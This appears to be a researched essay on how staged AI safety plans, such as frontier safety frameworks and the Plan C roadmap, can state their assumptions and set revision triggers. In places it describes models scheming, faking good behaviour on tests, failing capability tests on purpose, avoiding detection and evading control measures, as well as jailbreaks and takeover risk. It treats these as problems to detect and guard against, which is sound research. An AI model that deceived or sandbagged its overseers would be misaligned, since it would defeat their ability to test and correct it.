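# Revision triggers and resource reallocation in staged AI safety plans

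## What is a staged AI safety plan, and what does it assume?

A staged AI safety plan sets out what an AI developer or a government will do as AI systems grow more capable. It divides the future into periods, each with its own expected threats, safeguards and priorities, and a condition for moving on to the next. Large AI developers have published such plans since 2023, and independent researchers have written longer ones that extend to AI far beyond human ability.

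A threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm that specifies who or what acts, with which abilities, and by which route. Every stage of a plan depends on threat assumptions, which are beliefs about threats, for example that current models cannot yet talk a novice through making a biological weapon. If an assumption is wrong, a developer can follow its plan exactly and still be guarding against the wrong thing.

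### Why plan in stages

Safeguards are expensive. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, gives the example of a model that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still would want to use it to kill. A widely available model with the same knowledge would give expert advice to anyone who wanted to kill with these weapons.

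To guard against this, the developer has to make the model refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it (a "jailbreak"), without making it refuse nearly everything. Karnofsky called that an open problem. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. This is also an argument against ever publishing the weights of such a model, although open release has large benefits. These measures make little sense for a model that could not help a weapon-maker.

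The other difficulty is that the dangerous models do not exist when a developer writes the plan. Anthropic's chief executive made this point to governments in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Amodei argued that the general trend of improvement was predictable, because the available computing power was growing about eightfold a year, but that the arrival of any specific skill, including a dangerous one, was not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model might unexpectedly have a rocket boost. A developer who waits until a model is dangerous may then find that the safeguards take years to build.

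Making the safeguard conditional deals with both problems, at least in principle. It also makes agreement easier, because people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can sign the same commitment. The second group expects to do little more than testing. Karnofsky rightly counts this as a main attraction. But the commitment only sets aside their disagreement about timing. Both groups still have to believe that the condition describes the right danger, and that belief gets much less scrutiny than the dates do.

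### Frontier safety frameworks

Staged plans come in two kinds. The more common is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. These frameworks are built from if-then commitments, which state that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does.

Karnofsky's worked example shows how detailed one such commitment has to be. The condition, or "tripwire", is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (above 10%, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do that, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting the advice.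 The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, and if it cannot do so, it should not keep the model at all.

Nobody can run the test that this condition really calls for, since it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. So evaluators work with substitutes:

- Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen.
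- Volunteers work with a human expert on chat, who plays the part of a future model. The transcripts then supply questions for quicker tests.
- The model answers questions about biology and chemistry. In 2024 simple tests of this sort were the usual method.

The simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them proves little. Each substitute saves money but adds an assumption, for example that the stand-in task and the real one are hard for the same reasons.

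Anthropic was the first major AI company to adopt a framework like this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems, such as a chess program, that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. The threshold for the second condition was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic said it would pause if its ability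 to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to protect them.

Anthropic admitted that the biosafety comparison breaks down at the top of the scale, and described the whole exercise as "building the airplane while flying it". Laboratories can write rules for the most dangerous pathogens because those pathogens exist, but level 4 models did not. Anthropic therefore left that level blank and promised to define the warning signs for level 4 before training any level 3 model.

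At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Their policies differ greatly. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they set and assess their thresholds.

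Karnofsky acknowledges that the method suits sudden catastrophes that a developer can prevent, but does little for harms that build up over many small incidents. He also acknowledges that the risks that get attention today may turn out to be the wrong ones to focus on. He answers this in part by arguing that many threat models call for the same safeguards, above all securing model weights, so preparing for a mistaken threat is not always wasted work.

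Competitors are another weak point. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, stopping may achieve nothing. Karnofsky therefore suggests that early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause for when a less careful rival gets close to building something stronger. The second family of plans starts from this situation, which frameworks treat as an exception.

### Strategic roadmaps and Plan C

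A strategic roadmap covers the whole transition to very capable AI, including what competitors and governments do. *The Checklist*, a roadmap for an AI developer, is divided into chapters by stage. In the first stage, the developer prepares for high-stakes problems that have not fully arisen. Perhaps its top priority then is to stay close to the frontier, within demanding safety constraints, because safety research depends on access to the best models.

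A more ambitious example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it rather than forecasting it. The letter refers to a scale in Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which runs from A, with the most political will to prevent AI takeover, to E, where hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much the estimated risk depends on a plan's starting assumptions.

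Plan C is the middle case and the best worked example of a staged plan that states its assumptions. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen described it in 2026 in the alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040* that assumes much less lead time than Plan A. They present it as a very rough draft and expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan assumes.

Greenblatt and Larsen first assume that a responsible company is in front. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. By default, though, these leaders still lean towards pressing on, and will accept a large chance of disaster to improve their chances of winning. The second assumption is that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. It can use this lead to pause for safety, but each month it pauses shortens the lead by a month. Greenblatt and Larsen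 think the lead is too small to provide much assurance. They write that a takeover by AI systems with goals that nobody intended is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

The plan has four phases.

The **preparation** phase, which has already begun, is the period when AI systems are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research. It ends when AI systems more than triple the labour going into AI research, or can do virtually all the work of a fairly senior research engineer, as that job stood in early 2025. The tripling is in researchers' output. The rate of progress would rise by less, because it also depends on computing power.

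**Mitigation and elicitation** comes next, and both of those assumptions change. Systems are now capable enough that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, is a serious concern. They are also very useful for safety research if the company can elicit good work from them. In one version of the roadmap's estimate, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power 0.6. A threefold speed-up in AI research then gives a little under twofold for safety, and a fifteenfold one gives about fivefold. Between those two points, the roadmap's average speed-up for safety is about threefold. If the true exponent were much lower, the company would leave this phase with far less safety research than it had counted on. The condition for ending the phase would not reveal the shortfall, because it concerns only what the systems can do.

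That condition is a level of general ability called Min-H, short for minimum handoff. Handoff is when people deliberately let AI systems manage further AI development. At Min-H, the systems are capable enough for this, though not necessarily trustworthy enough. They could at least automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work.

The pause begins at Min-H by default. The company stops raising general capabilities and uses most of its lead to make the systems trustworthy and good at safety work. It saves the rest so that the systems have time to proceed safely after the handoff. The reasoning for stopping at Min-H rather than earlier seems to be that more capable systems do more useful safety research, and that the risk below this level is fairly low compared with the risk above it. The case for waiting depends heavily on the second claim, which the roadmap leaves mostly implicit. Min-H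 is also hard to place on any scale. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI would be speeding up AI research by then ran from fivefold to a hundredfold.

The plan allows a company to pause earlier if it has an unusually large lead, or if its security is so poor that Chinese progress comes mainly from leaked models and methods. In the second case, slowing down also slows the competitor, so the company gives up almost nothing. The company might instead push beyond Min-H if safety research were held up mainly by the limits of the AI systems doing it.

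**After the handoff**, which ends the pause, AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside risks, and make the strategic decisions. This phase has no end condition. Greenblatt and Larsen only sketch where it might lead: competitors adopt the leader's safety methods, the leader outpaces them, or the leader stops them through regulation or sabotage. They doubt that companies will reach this point on purpose. They guess that companies will instead race past the thresholds without ever deciding on a handoff, until people are too slow to follow what is happening.

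### Carrying out the plan and changing it

The conditions for moving between these phases, like the tripwires in a framework, are stage triggers. They move the plan to its next stage without changing the plan itself. A revision trigger requires people to reconsider the plan's assumptions, thresholds or stages. The two are easy to confuse because new evidence sets off both.

Suppose a developer sets its biology threshold at a model that can advise a novice as well as a human expert could. A new model reaches that threshold because novices succeed at the stand-in laboratory tasks with its help. The plan works as intended when the developer then takes the steps it decided on beforehand: restricting access, locking down the weights, and holding back the release if the safeguards are not ready.

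Suppose that no model is near the threshold, and researchers run the experiment with human experts instead. They let half the novices message a specialist throughout, and these novices do as badly as the rest. This would suggest that a lack of expert advice wasn't what held novices back, and that the threshold measured the wrong thing. The novices may be failing at the manual work, which a specialist can't do for them by message. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that an experiment like this can test whether the basic model of the risk is sound.

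After that result, the developer has to find out what actually holds novices back and write a new threshold for it. Switching on the next stage's safeguards would be a strange response, and so would carrying on as before just because no model has crossed the existing threshold. The danger may be further off than the plan assumed, or it may be closer by another route, such as a model connected to laboratory equipment that does the manual work itself. OpenAI's higher biology threshold already covers that possibility. Developers prepare the response to a stage trigger in advance, but nobody has yet written one for this finding.

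The evidence can also come from outside AI. Karnofsky points out that tight enough restrictions on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. In 2023, Anthropic similarly allowed for a model's level to fall if defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere, but not merely because a competitor's model was equally dangerous.

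There is reason to expect such findings, because developers do not agree on what to measure, and a model could cross one developer's threshold without crossing the others'. Among the thresholds that METR collected, Anthropic's is whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon. OpenAI's also concerns novices, but with the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for the model's help. Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected from attackers with low to medium resources.

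Developers revise their plans. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, including a thorough rewrite in February 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which changed the plan itself, whatever prompted it.

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have some provision for updates. Anthropic had already promised in its first policy to create a formal process for changing its safety levels in response to new information. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Arrangements like these determine when people will review the plan and who has to agree to a change, but a revision trigger has to specify what finding would make a change necessary.

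In Plan C, reaching Min-H a year early is a stage trigger that only makes the pause start sooner. Learning that the company's lead is three years, or that it has no lead at all, removes an assumption the whole plan depends on. Much of the evidence between these two cases is harder to classify. Greenblatt and Larsen say in advance that signs of scheming should lengthen the pause and that fast competitors should shorten it, and they have fallbacks in case their research methods fail. Such evidence changes what the company does, but the plan already provides for it. Anthropic's promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model is another borderline case. It requires the company to write new rules, but it works as a stage trigger because those rules fill a gap Anthropic left on purpose and don't overturn any of its assumptions.

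## How can a plan state its assumptions so that evidence can overturn them?

Planners can write a revision trigger only for an assumption they know they have made. Few organisations list their assumptions, and the unstated ones often matter most. The US Army faced this problem at the end of the Cold War, and its work led to a planning method that covers every step from finding an assumption to preparing for its failure.

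### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army used to plan for a single most likely future, extrapolated from trends. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future was likely enough to plan for. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative that RAND, an American research institute, developed over four years of work for the Army. Planners start with an existing plan and look for what could make it fail.

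The first of its five steps is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They deliberately include assertions whether or not they are true, because people tend to treat their firmest judgements as facts and would leave them off a list of doubtful beliefs. Planners find unstated assumptions by looking for choices in the plan. They can infer nothing from a promise to produce the best soldiers, since no army would choose to produce the worst, but they can learn more from a decision to favour attack over defence, which makes sense only in a certain kind of world. The same method works on an AI plan. A developer that promises rigorous testing has assumed very little, but one that tests again after every fourfold increase in computing power has assumed that nothing dangerous will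 appear between tests.

The second step is to find the assumptions that are important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it were false. Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls these assumptions "load-bearing". The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but it would have operated in the same way without them, so this assumption bore little load. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective bore a great deal. RAND's team and the people who wrote a draft Army doctrine agreed that it rested on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Of the nine that the team printed as examples, arguably only the unstated ones bore any load.

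An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the plan's period. Without that time limit, every assumption would be vulnerable. To find plausible events, RAND asked sixteen experts, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after thirty years of sleep. Each had to work out what the Army was now for by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed what they thought could have changed, without requiring them to predict anything. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. If it did not, the assumption that the Army would play a primary role in keeping global stability could fail. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might do this step better than insiders, although the first step requires people who know the organisation well.

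For each vulnerable assumption, planners then name signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming weaker or stronger. This is hard because planners have to judge what collection of cases for and against would be enough. For example, if the United Nations settled one conflict, that would not show it had replaced America as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues doubted that settling seven in a row would.

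Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests how a government project could learn whether powerful AI is hard to align, meaning hard to make behave as intended. Continuing trouble with deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) would suggest that alignment is hard, while remedies that keep working as models grow would suggest that it is easier. A project could easily see both in the same quarter, so it needs to agree on its metrics beforehand, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends.

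A signpost must also be genuine. Military planners worry about an enemy sending false messages. AI developers face an odder version of this problem, because the false message may come from the model they are testing.

The last two steps produce shaping actions, which are meant to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. In Dewar's example of a dinner date, repairing an unreliable car is shaping and asking to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

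Before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which would be profitable only if gas stayed expensive. The price depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas, and Shell's planners thought a reforming Soviet government could lead to its removal. Their signpost was the rise of particular reformers, including Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell also began research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell at a premium, which Dewar and colleagues count as shaping.

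An organisation can't take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a test for what can wait. Planners ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well they can see the failure coming, and how long the response takes. An action can wait if a warning will leave enough time for it. If no warning will come, waiting is safe only when the response is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Planners should consider all other actions for the current plan.

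There is little evidence that all this improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that one plan's history cannot prove that the method works unless a competing plan is run in parallel, so they rely on planners finding it useful. Dewar's example from business is mixed. In late 2000 the method's developers told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed a continuing boom. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market turned before the company had fully done so.

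### Safety cases and defeaters

Another way to write down assumptions is the safety case, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two.

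Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The evidence is that the model fails a set of laboratory questions. The argument is that the questions are easier than the real task and that the testers got the model's best performance. A defeater is a specific doubt that would break this argument if true. For example, the model might have failed on purpose, or a user might later connect it to tools that the testers never tried. When developers write each defeater beside the claim it threatens, with their reason for setting it aside, they also record what evidence should change their minds. *Safety Cases Explained* describes an outside reviewer doing this by finding an assumption under which the safeguards fail, so that the developer can adapt the case.

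*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two safety cases against misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause harm. In the second, the developer accepts that the model has this ability but argues that the safeguards have withstood attack. Shah and colleagues propose that a red team, people who play the attacker, test the assumptions in the second argument. They would give the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try much harder. They would also keep the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that it is less likely to share their blind spots.

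A safety case based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities can be correct when a developer makes it but no longer hold two models later. AISI relied on this kind of case when it began its work on safety cases, noting that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe harms such as irreversible loss of human control.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats a safety case as an argument that should continue from development until after deployment. Cârlan and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 2024 with "dynamic safety cases", in which each claim has an indicator that the developer keeps monitoring after release. If the developer claims that its filters stop nearly all requests for weapons advice, the indicator might be the number of successful jailbreaks that outside testers report each month. Once that number passes a set level, the claim loses its support, and so does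 every conclusion that depends on it. The indicator is a signpost, and its place in the argument also shows the developer what else it has to reconsider.

Writing a safety case forces researchers to make their reasoning explicit, as *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* acknowledges, but having to argue that the system is safe invites motivated reasoning. RAND's Assumption-Based Planning partly avoids this problem because planners start by asking what could break the plan. The method also covers beliefs about competitors, governments and the pace of progress. A staged plan depends on these beliefs, and there is no deployed system to monitor for evidence about them.

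### How two AI plans state their assumptions

Google DeepMind's approach is unusually open about what it takes for granted. Shah and colleagues name five core assumptions and explain what each means for their work:

| Assumption | What follows for safety work |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, which relies on learning, search and growing computing power | Researchers can design safeguards for systems of this kind |
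| AI ability will not stop at the human level | Human overseers will need help from AI |
| Timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI is plausible by 2030 | Developers need safeguards that they can add quickly to present systems |
| AI may accelerate its own development | AI will have to speed up safety work too |
| Ability will not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually | Developers can find mistakes by testing successive models, and can defer more distant risks |

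The assumptions in the second, third and fourth rows are mostly that something could happen. Little evidence could overturn them soon, and if they are wrong, a developer that prepared for them will have wasted effort but put no one in danger. The plan depends on the first and fifth assumptions, and evidence could more easily overturn those.

Shah and colleagues state two objections that would prove them wrong about the current paradigm continuing. These objections serve as defeaters, though they don't use that name. The first is that progress stalls before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but the danger would not arise either. The second is that a new paradigm replaces the current one. Many of their plans would then no longer be appropriate, and they say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. They argue against the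 first objection only up to 2030, and expect to revise some of their beliefs later.

This comes close to a revision trigger, but someone would still have to decide how much progress a rival method must show before it counts as a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly enough to include tool use and AI agents. Their two examples of something outside it are emulations of human minds and systems that barely use learning.

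Shah and colleagues define their continuity assumption more carefully. It places no limit on how much AI can improve in a month, so fast progress alone is no evidence against it. A signpost would have to compare a model's ability with the computing power and effort that went into it. The assumption matters because it allows DeepMind to postpone work on some risks. One is goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. Shah and colleagues set this risk aside in 2025 because models seemed too weak at learning new skills on the spot, and they asked researchers to keep monitoring that ability. They mention ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that tests it. Specifying a score that would reopen the question would complete the signpost. Hastings-Woodhouse is less confident about continuity, and wants technical teams to report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals as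 well as after set increases in computing power.

The two plans disagree about an assumption that affects how resources should be allocated. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research and capabilities research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. If capabilities research sped up significantly more, they write, developers might need to invest more in applying AI to safety. Greenblatt and Larsen, in the Plan C roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, already assume such a gap. A developer could find out which assumption is more accurate by measuring both speed-ups in its own teams.

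Plan C's assumptions are less orderly but closer to daily decisions. The way it divides research effort in the second phase depends on many assumptions, including that nobody has yet caught a model scheming and that methods for containing untrusted models are "basically working". A company would know when the first had failed, but it could argue for months about whether the second had.

Greenblatt and Larsen also say how their research methods might fail. The plan depends on three:

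- Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to get round them.
- Misalignment analogies are models that resemble a schemer in some way, which researchers build and study to find remedies.
- Behavioural tests examine how AI systems do on tasks like those they would have after the handoff.

Each method could fail in three ways. The company may know that the method has failed, because it cannot make progress with it or cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The method may work, but too slowly to finish in time. Or it may fail while everyone believes that it works.

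When the company knows about the problem, it can give up the objective or use techniques it has strong reason to trust without testing them on the problem itself. Greenblatt and Larsen think the most promising technique is to keep the model's reasoning readable, so that it cannot scheme undetected.

A trigger needs an observation that comes out differently when the assumption is false. If a method fails unnoticed, a trigger that depends on that method won't work. Behavioural tests, for example, assume that the model isn't faking good behaviour. If it is faking well, its scores look the same as an honest model's, and they may rise as researchers train it against the tests. A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because it relies on the same misleading scores. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge that the company cannot update its plans in this case and is simply in trouble, although another safeguard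 may still work.

A company can test its detection methods beforehand by building models that scheme and checking whether the methods catch them, though a model trained to scheme may be easier to catch than one that started scheming on its own. It can also apply Dewar's test for what can wait. This failure may come without warning, and a response would take too long once it was obvious, so the company should fund independent defences now, without waiting for a trigger.

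The roadmap has a separate contingency for the luckier case in which the company catches a production model scheming. The company reconsiders whether its current uses of the model are still justified and informs the public. It keeps records good enough to persuade a suspicious competitor or foreign government that nobody staged the incident. Ideally, it prevents its models from learning that one was caught, and at minimum it tests how they behave if they know. It also improves its safeguards and uses the evidence to argue for Plan A, in which governments slow development down.

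Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure whether the company should then train the model not to repeat the behaviour, because this might mainly teach it to avoid detection. They think the training might still be worth it in a desperate rush, or if the company has many other ways of detecting scheming. They also warn that governments may not be persuaded, so a company has to be ready to keep catching its models and keep deploying them. The plan divides its research effort on the assumption that no model has been caught, so an incident should also trigger a revision of that division.

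### One assumption written out in full

Take the sentence "our models cannot substantially speed up AI research". At the leading companies it is already in dispute, so imagine a smaller developer somewhat behind them, writing in January 2027. As it stands, the sentence could survive almost any evidence, because "substantially" can always mean a little more than the latest result. A usable record might look like this:

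| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our research staff produce less than three times as much with our models as they would without them. |
| Signpost | Every quarter, we assign 60 real research tasks at random to staff working with or without AI, and compare how long they take. |
| Level | The top of the 80% range for the speed-up reaches three. |
| Date of expiry | 30 June 2027, or the day we start training a larger model, if that comes first. |
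| Owner | The head of internal audit, who reports to the board. |
| Consequence | The board reviews every date in the plan within three weeks. No larger training run starts until it has finished. |

The threefold figure comes from Plan C, where it helps mark the end of the preparation phase. The other numbers are illustrative.

Like Plan C's figure, the claim refers to researchers' output. The rate of progress rises less than output does, so a developer that watched only that rate might conclude that little had changed after its staff had become three times as productive.

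Suppose the first quarter's test gives a speed-up of 1.6, with a range from 1.2 to 2.1, so the claim stands. In the second quarter, the estimate is 2.2, with a range from 1.5 to 3.2. The trigger fires because the top of the range is now above three, even though the best estimate is still well below it. The developer chose this rule in January, before anyone stood to lose a training run because of it.

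This signpost will get worse with time. Staff used to the models may refuse to do tasks without them, or volunteer only tasks the models do badly. After a year there might be no proper comparison left. The expiry date deals with this because the claim then counts as false until somebody renews it with new evidence, so not running the test has the same effect as a bad result. The date also gives the claim the time limit that Dewar and colleagues require before anyone can judge whether it is vulnerable.

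The head of research would be a poor owner, despite being the natural choice, because reporting a bad result would stop their own projects. Dewar and colleagues similarly separate planners, who identify threats to the plan, from leaders, who decide what to do about them. They add that the best monitor may be outside the organisation. In this case, an outside evaluator could design the tasks.

This is a revision trigger because it requires the board to reconsider the plan's dates. The developer scheduled its testing and the building of its safeguards around research at roughly human speed, and it has now learned that this schedule may be wrong. Pausing training stops the problem from growing while the board reconsiders the dates.

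The developer could also take a shaping action by restricting its own researchers' use of the models to keep the claim true, but this would probably be unpopular. A more realistic option is to hedge by starting early on better protection for the model's weights. If that protection takes a year to build, a quarterly test cannot give enough warning, so the work should begin in January whatever the first result is.

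### Testing the method on the plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a real plan to test this on. It reconstructs the plan for AI safety as it looked in mid-2024. A commenter objected that this was one group's plan and that others in the field were pursuing different ones. The list of assumptions was also reconstructed two years later, and signposts are easy to choose once the outcome is known.

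The plan had three stages. The first was to buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments to stop if models became dangerous. In the second, developers would build AI strong enough to double or triple research productivity and find ways to get useful, trustworthy work out of it. The third was to turn that work into technical and political solutions. This stage received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it".

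The author's first assumption was that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for commitments that allowed a pause later. By April 2026 the author, who had helped write the original proposal for such commitments, thought the commitments were unlikely to hold. Other companies' policies were less strict than Anthropic's, xAI had plausibly broken its policy, and Anthropic had loosened its own.

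The obvious signpost for this, a count of the policies that include conditions for halting development, would have looked fairly reassuring, because most of the policies that METR compared in December 2025 had them. A better signpost is a company relaxing a rule as it approaches one of its thresholds. That is much clearer evidence, but it comes at about the moment when the commitment was supposed to work. Comparing the strictness of each new policy with the first would have given an earlier but more debatable warning.

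The plan also needed time, but nobody had written down how much. The author recalls a general sense in 2024 that progress was fast, but no good measure of how fast. By 2026, it seemed impossible to rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, first published in March 2025, would have been a good signpost, but planners in 2024 would have had to pay someone to develop them. They could at least have written that the plan required, say, five more years before nearly full automation of coding. METR's trend would then have contradicted that written assumption about a year before the author's review.

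The American election was the clearest signpost. Planners knew its date in advance, and its result was public within days. The author remembers thinking, as the first results came in, that AI governance had just become much harder. The new administration went on to oppose or revoke many of the policies that the author had counted as progress. The author saw the warning at once, but the reconstructed plan does not specify which policy work to stop, or where to send the people doing it, if the election went this way, and the author's written reassessment came seventeen months later.

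Two other disappointments are harder to judge. Ambitious research, such as the attempt to explain in detail how neural networks compute, had not paid off in a major way. But the plan was partly to scope out such work for AI to take over later, so slow progress by 2026 does not refute the plan. An expiry date would have required supporters to say when they expected results.

The plan also involved investing heavily in Anthropic, which by the author's estimate went from employing the largest share of the field's talent to employing most of it. The author regrets the loss of independence but does not think the concentration is clearly bad in itself, and commenters disputed how concentrated the talent had become. Anthropic's share would have passed a signpost set at 50%, but people would not have agreed on what that meant.

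In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with OpenAI, so plans that relied on a careful company having a lead were hard to believe in. *Have we already lost?* (2026) counts Anthropic's competitiveness among its new reasons for optimism. Planners tend to watch for bad news, but this good news also deserved a review because it revived an option that the 2024 plan had treated as a distant second choice.

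The assumption that held up best was that improvised techniques could keep getting useful work out of AI systems. In April 2026 the author reported that models were still bad at covert action, that the written reasoning of at least OpenAI's models remained relatively honest, and that nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a developer's work. But the author also noted that models were increasingly aware of being tested, which weakens the first two observations because they come largely from tests. The third is limited too, because nobody would have seen sabotage that succeeded.

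## What makes a good revision trigger?

The American election gave supporters of the 2024 AI safety plan a clear signpost, but nobody had decided what should follow from the result. A revision trigger settles that in advance by specifying what people will observe, what level requires action, who declares that it has been reached, what must then happen and by when, and what happens if nobody decides.

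### The parts of a trigger

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a small trigger with nearly all of these parts for its own research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors what the models do during training and testing. If the software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are therefore expected to pause if they are still unsure, but a person has to order the pause. A stricter version would stop the job automatically when the 30 minutes ran out.

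That trigger stops a computing job but doesn't change the company's plans. The rule for changing the plans is much looser. Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reviews the list of dangers it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information". Employees may disagree about whether a result is significant, and the clause includes no way to settle the disagreement and no deadline for doing so.

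Choosing what to observe usually means trading speed against certainty. OpenAI defines its highest level of AI self-improvement in two ways, using a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator is harder to dispute, but it takes longer to confirm. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company could build about three more generations before declaring the level reached.

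Even a numerical level can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold at which automated research doubles the rate of AI progress. In its example, an ordinary year multiplies computing power by three and the efficiency of algorithms by three, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Readers pointed out that the February 2026 version could also mean doubling researchers' output, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it changed the definition again to exclude cases in which progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

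The same threshold shows why it matters who declares that a trigger has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the models of mid-July were already past it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but a difference of nearly four months is large for a trigger meant to give early warning. METR had seen extensive private data and could publish its disagreement, but its finding did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

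Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decisions on its risk assessments. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These arrangements are at least clear about who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto, and seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role. One compromise would be to let an outside evaluator's finding start a review while the developer keeps control of the response.

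Deadlines need a starting point that the developer cannot easily postpone. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it is using an internal model with significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start at the determination, a slow assessment delays the deadline. Counting from the day the model went into use would prevent this.

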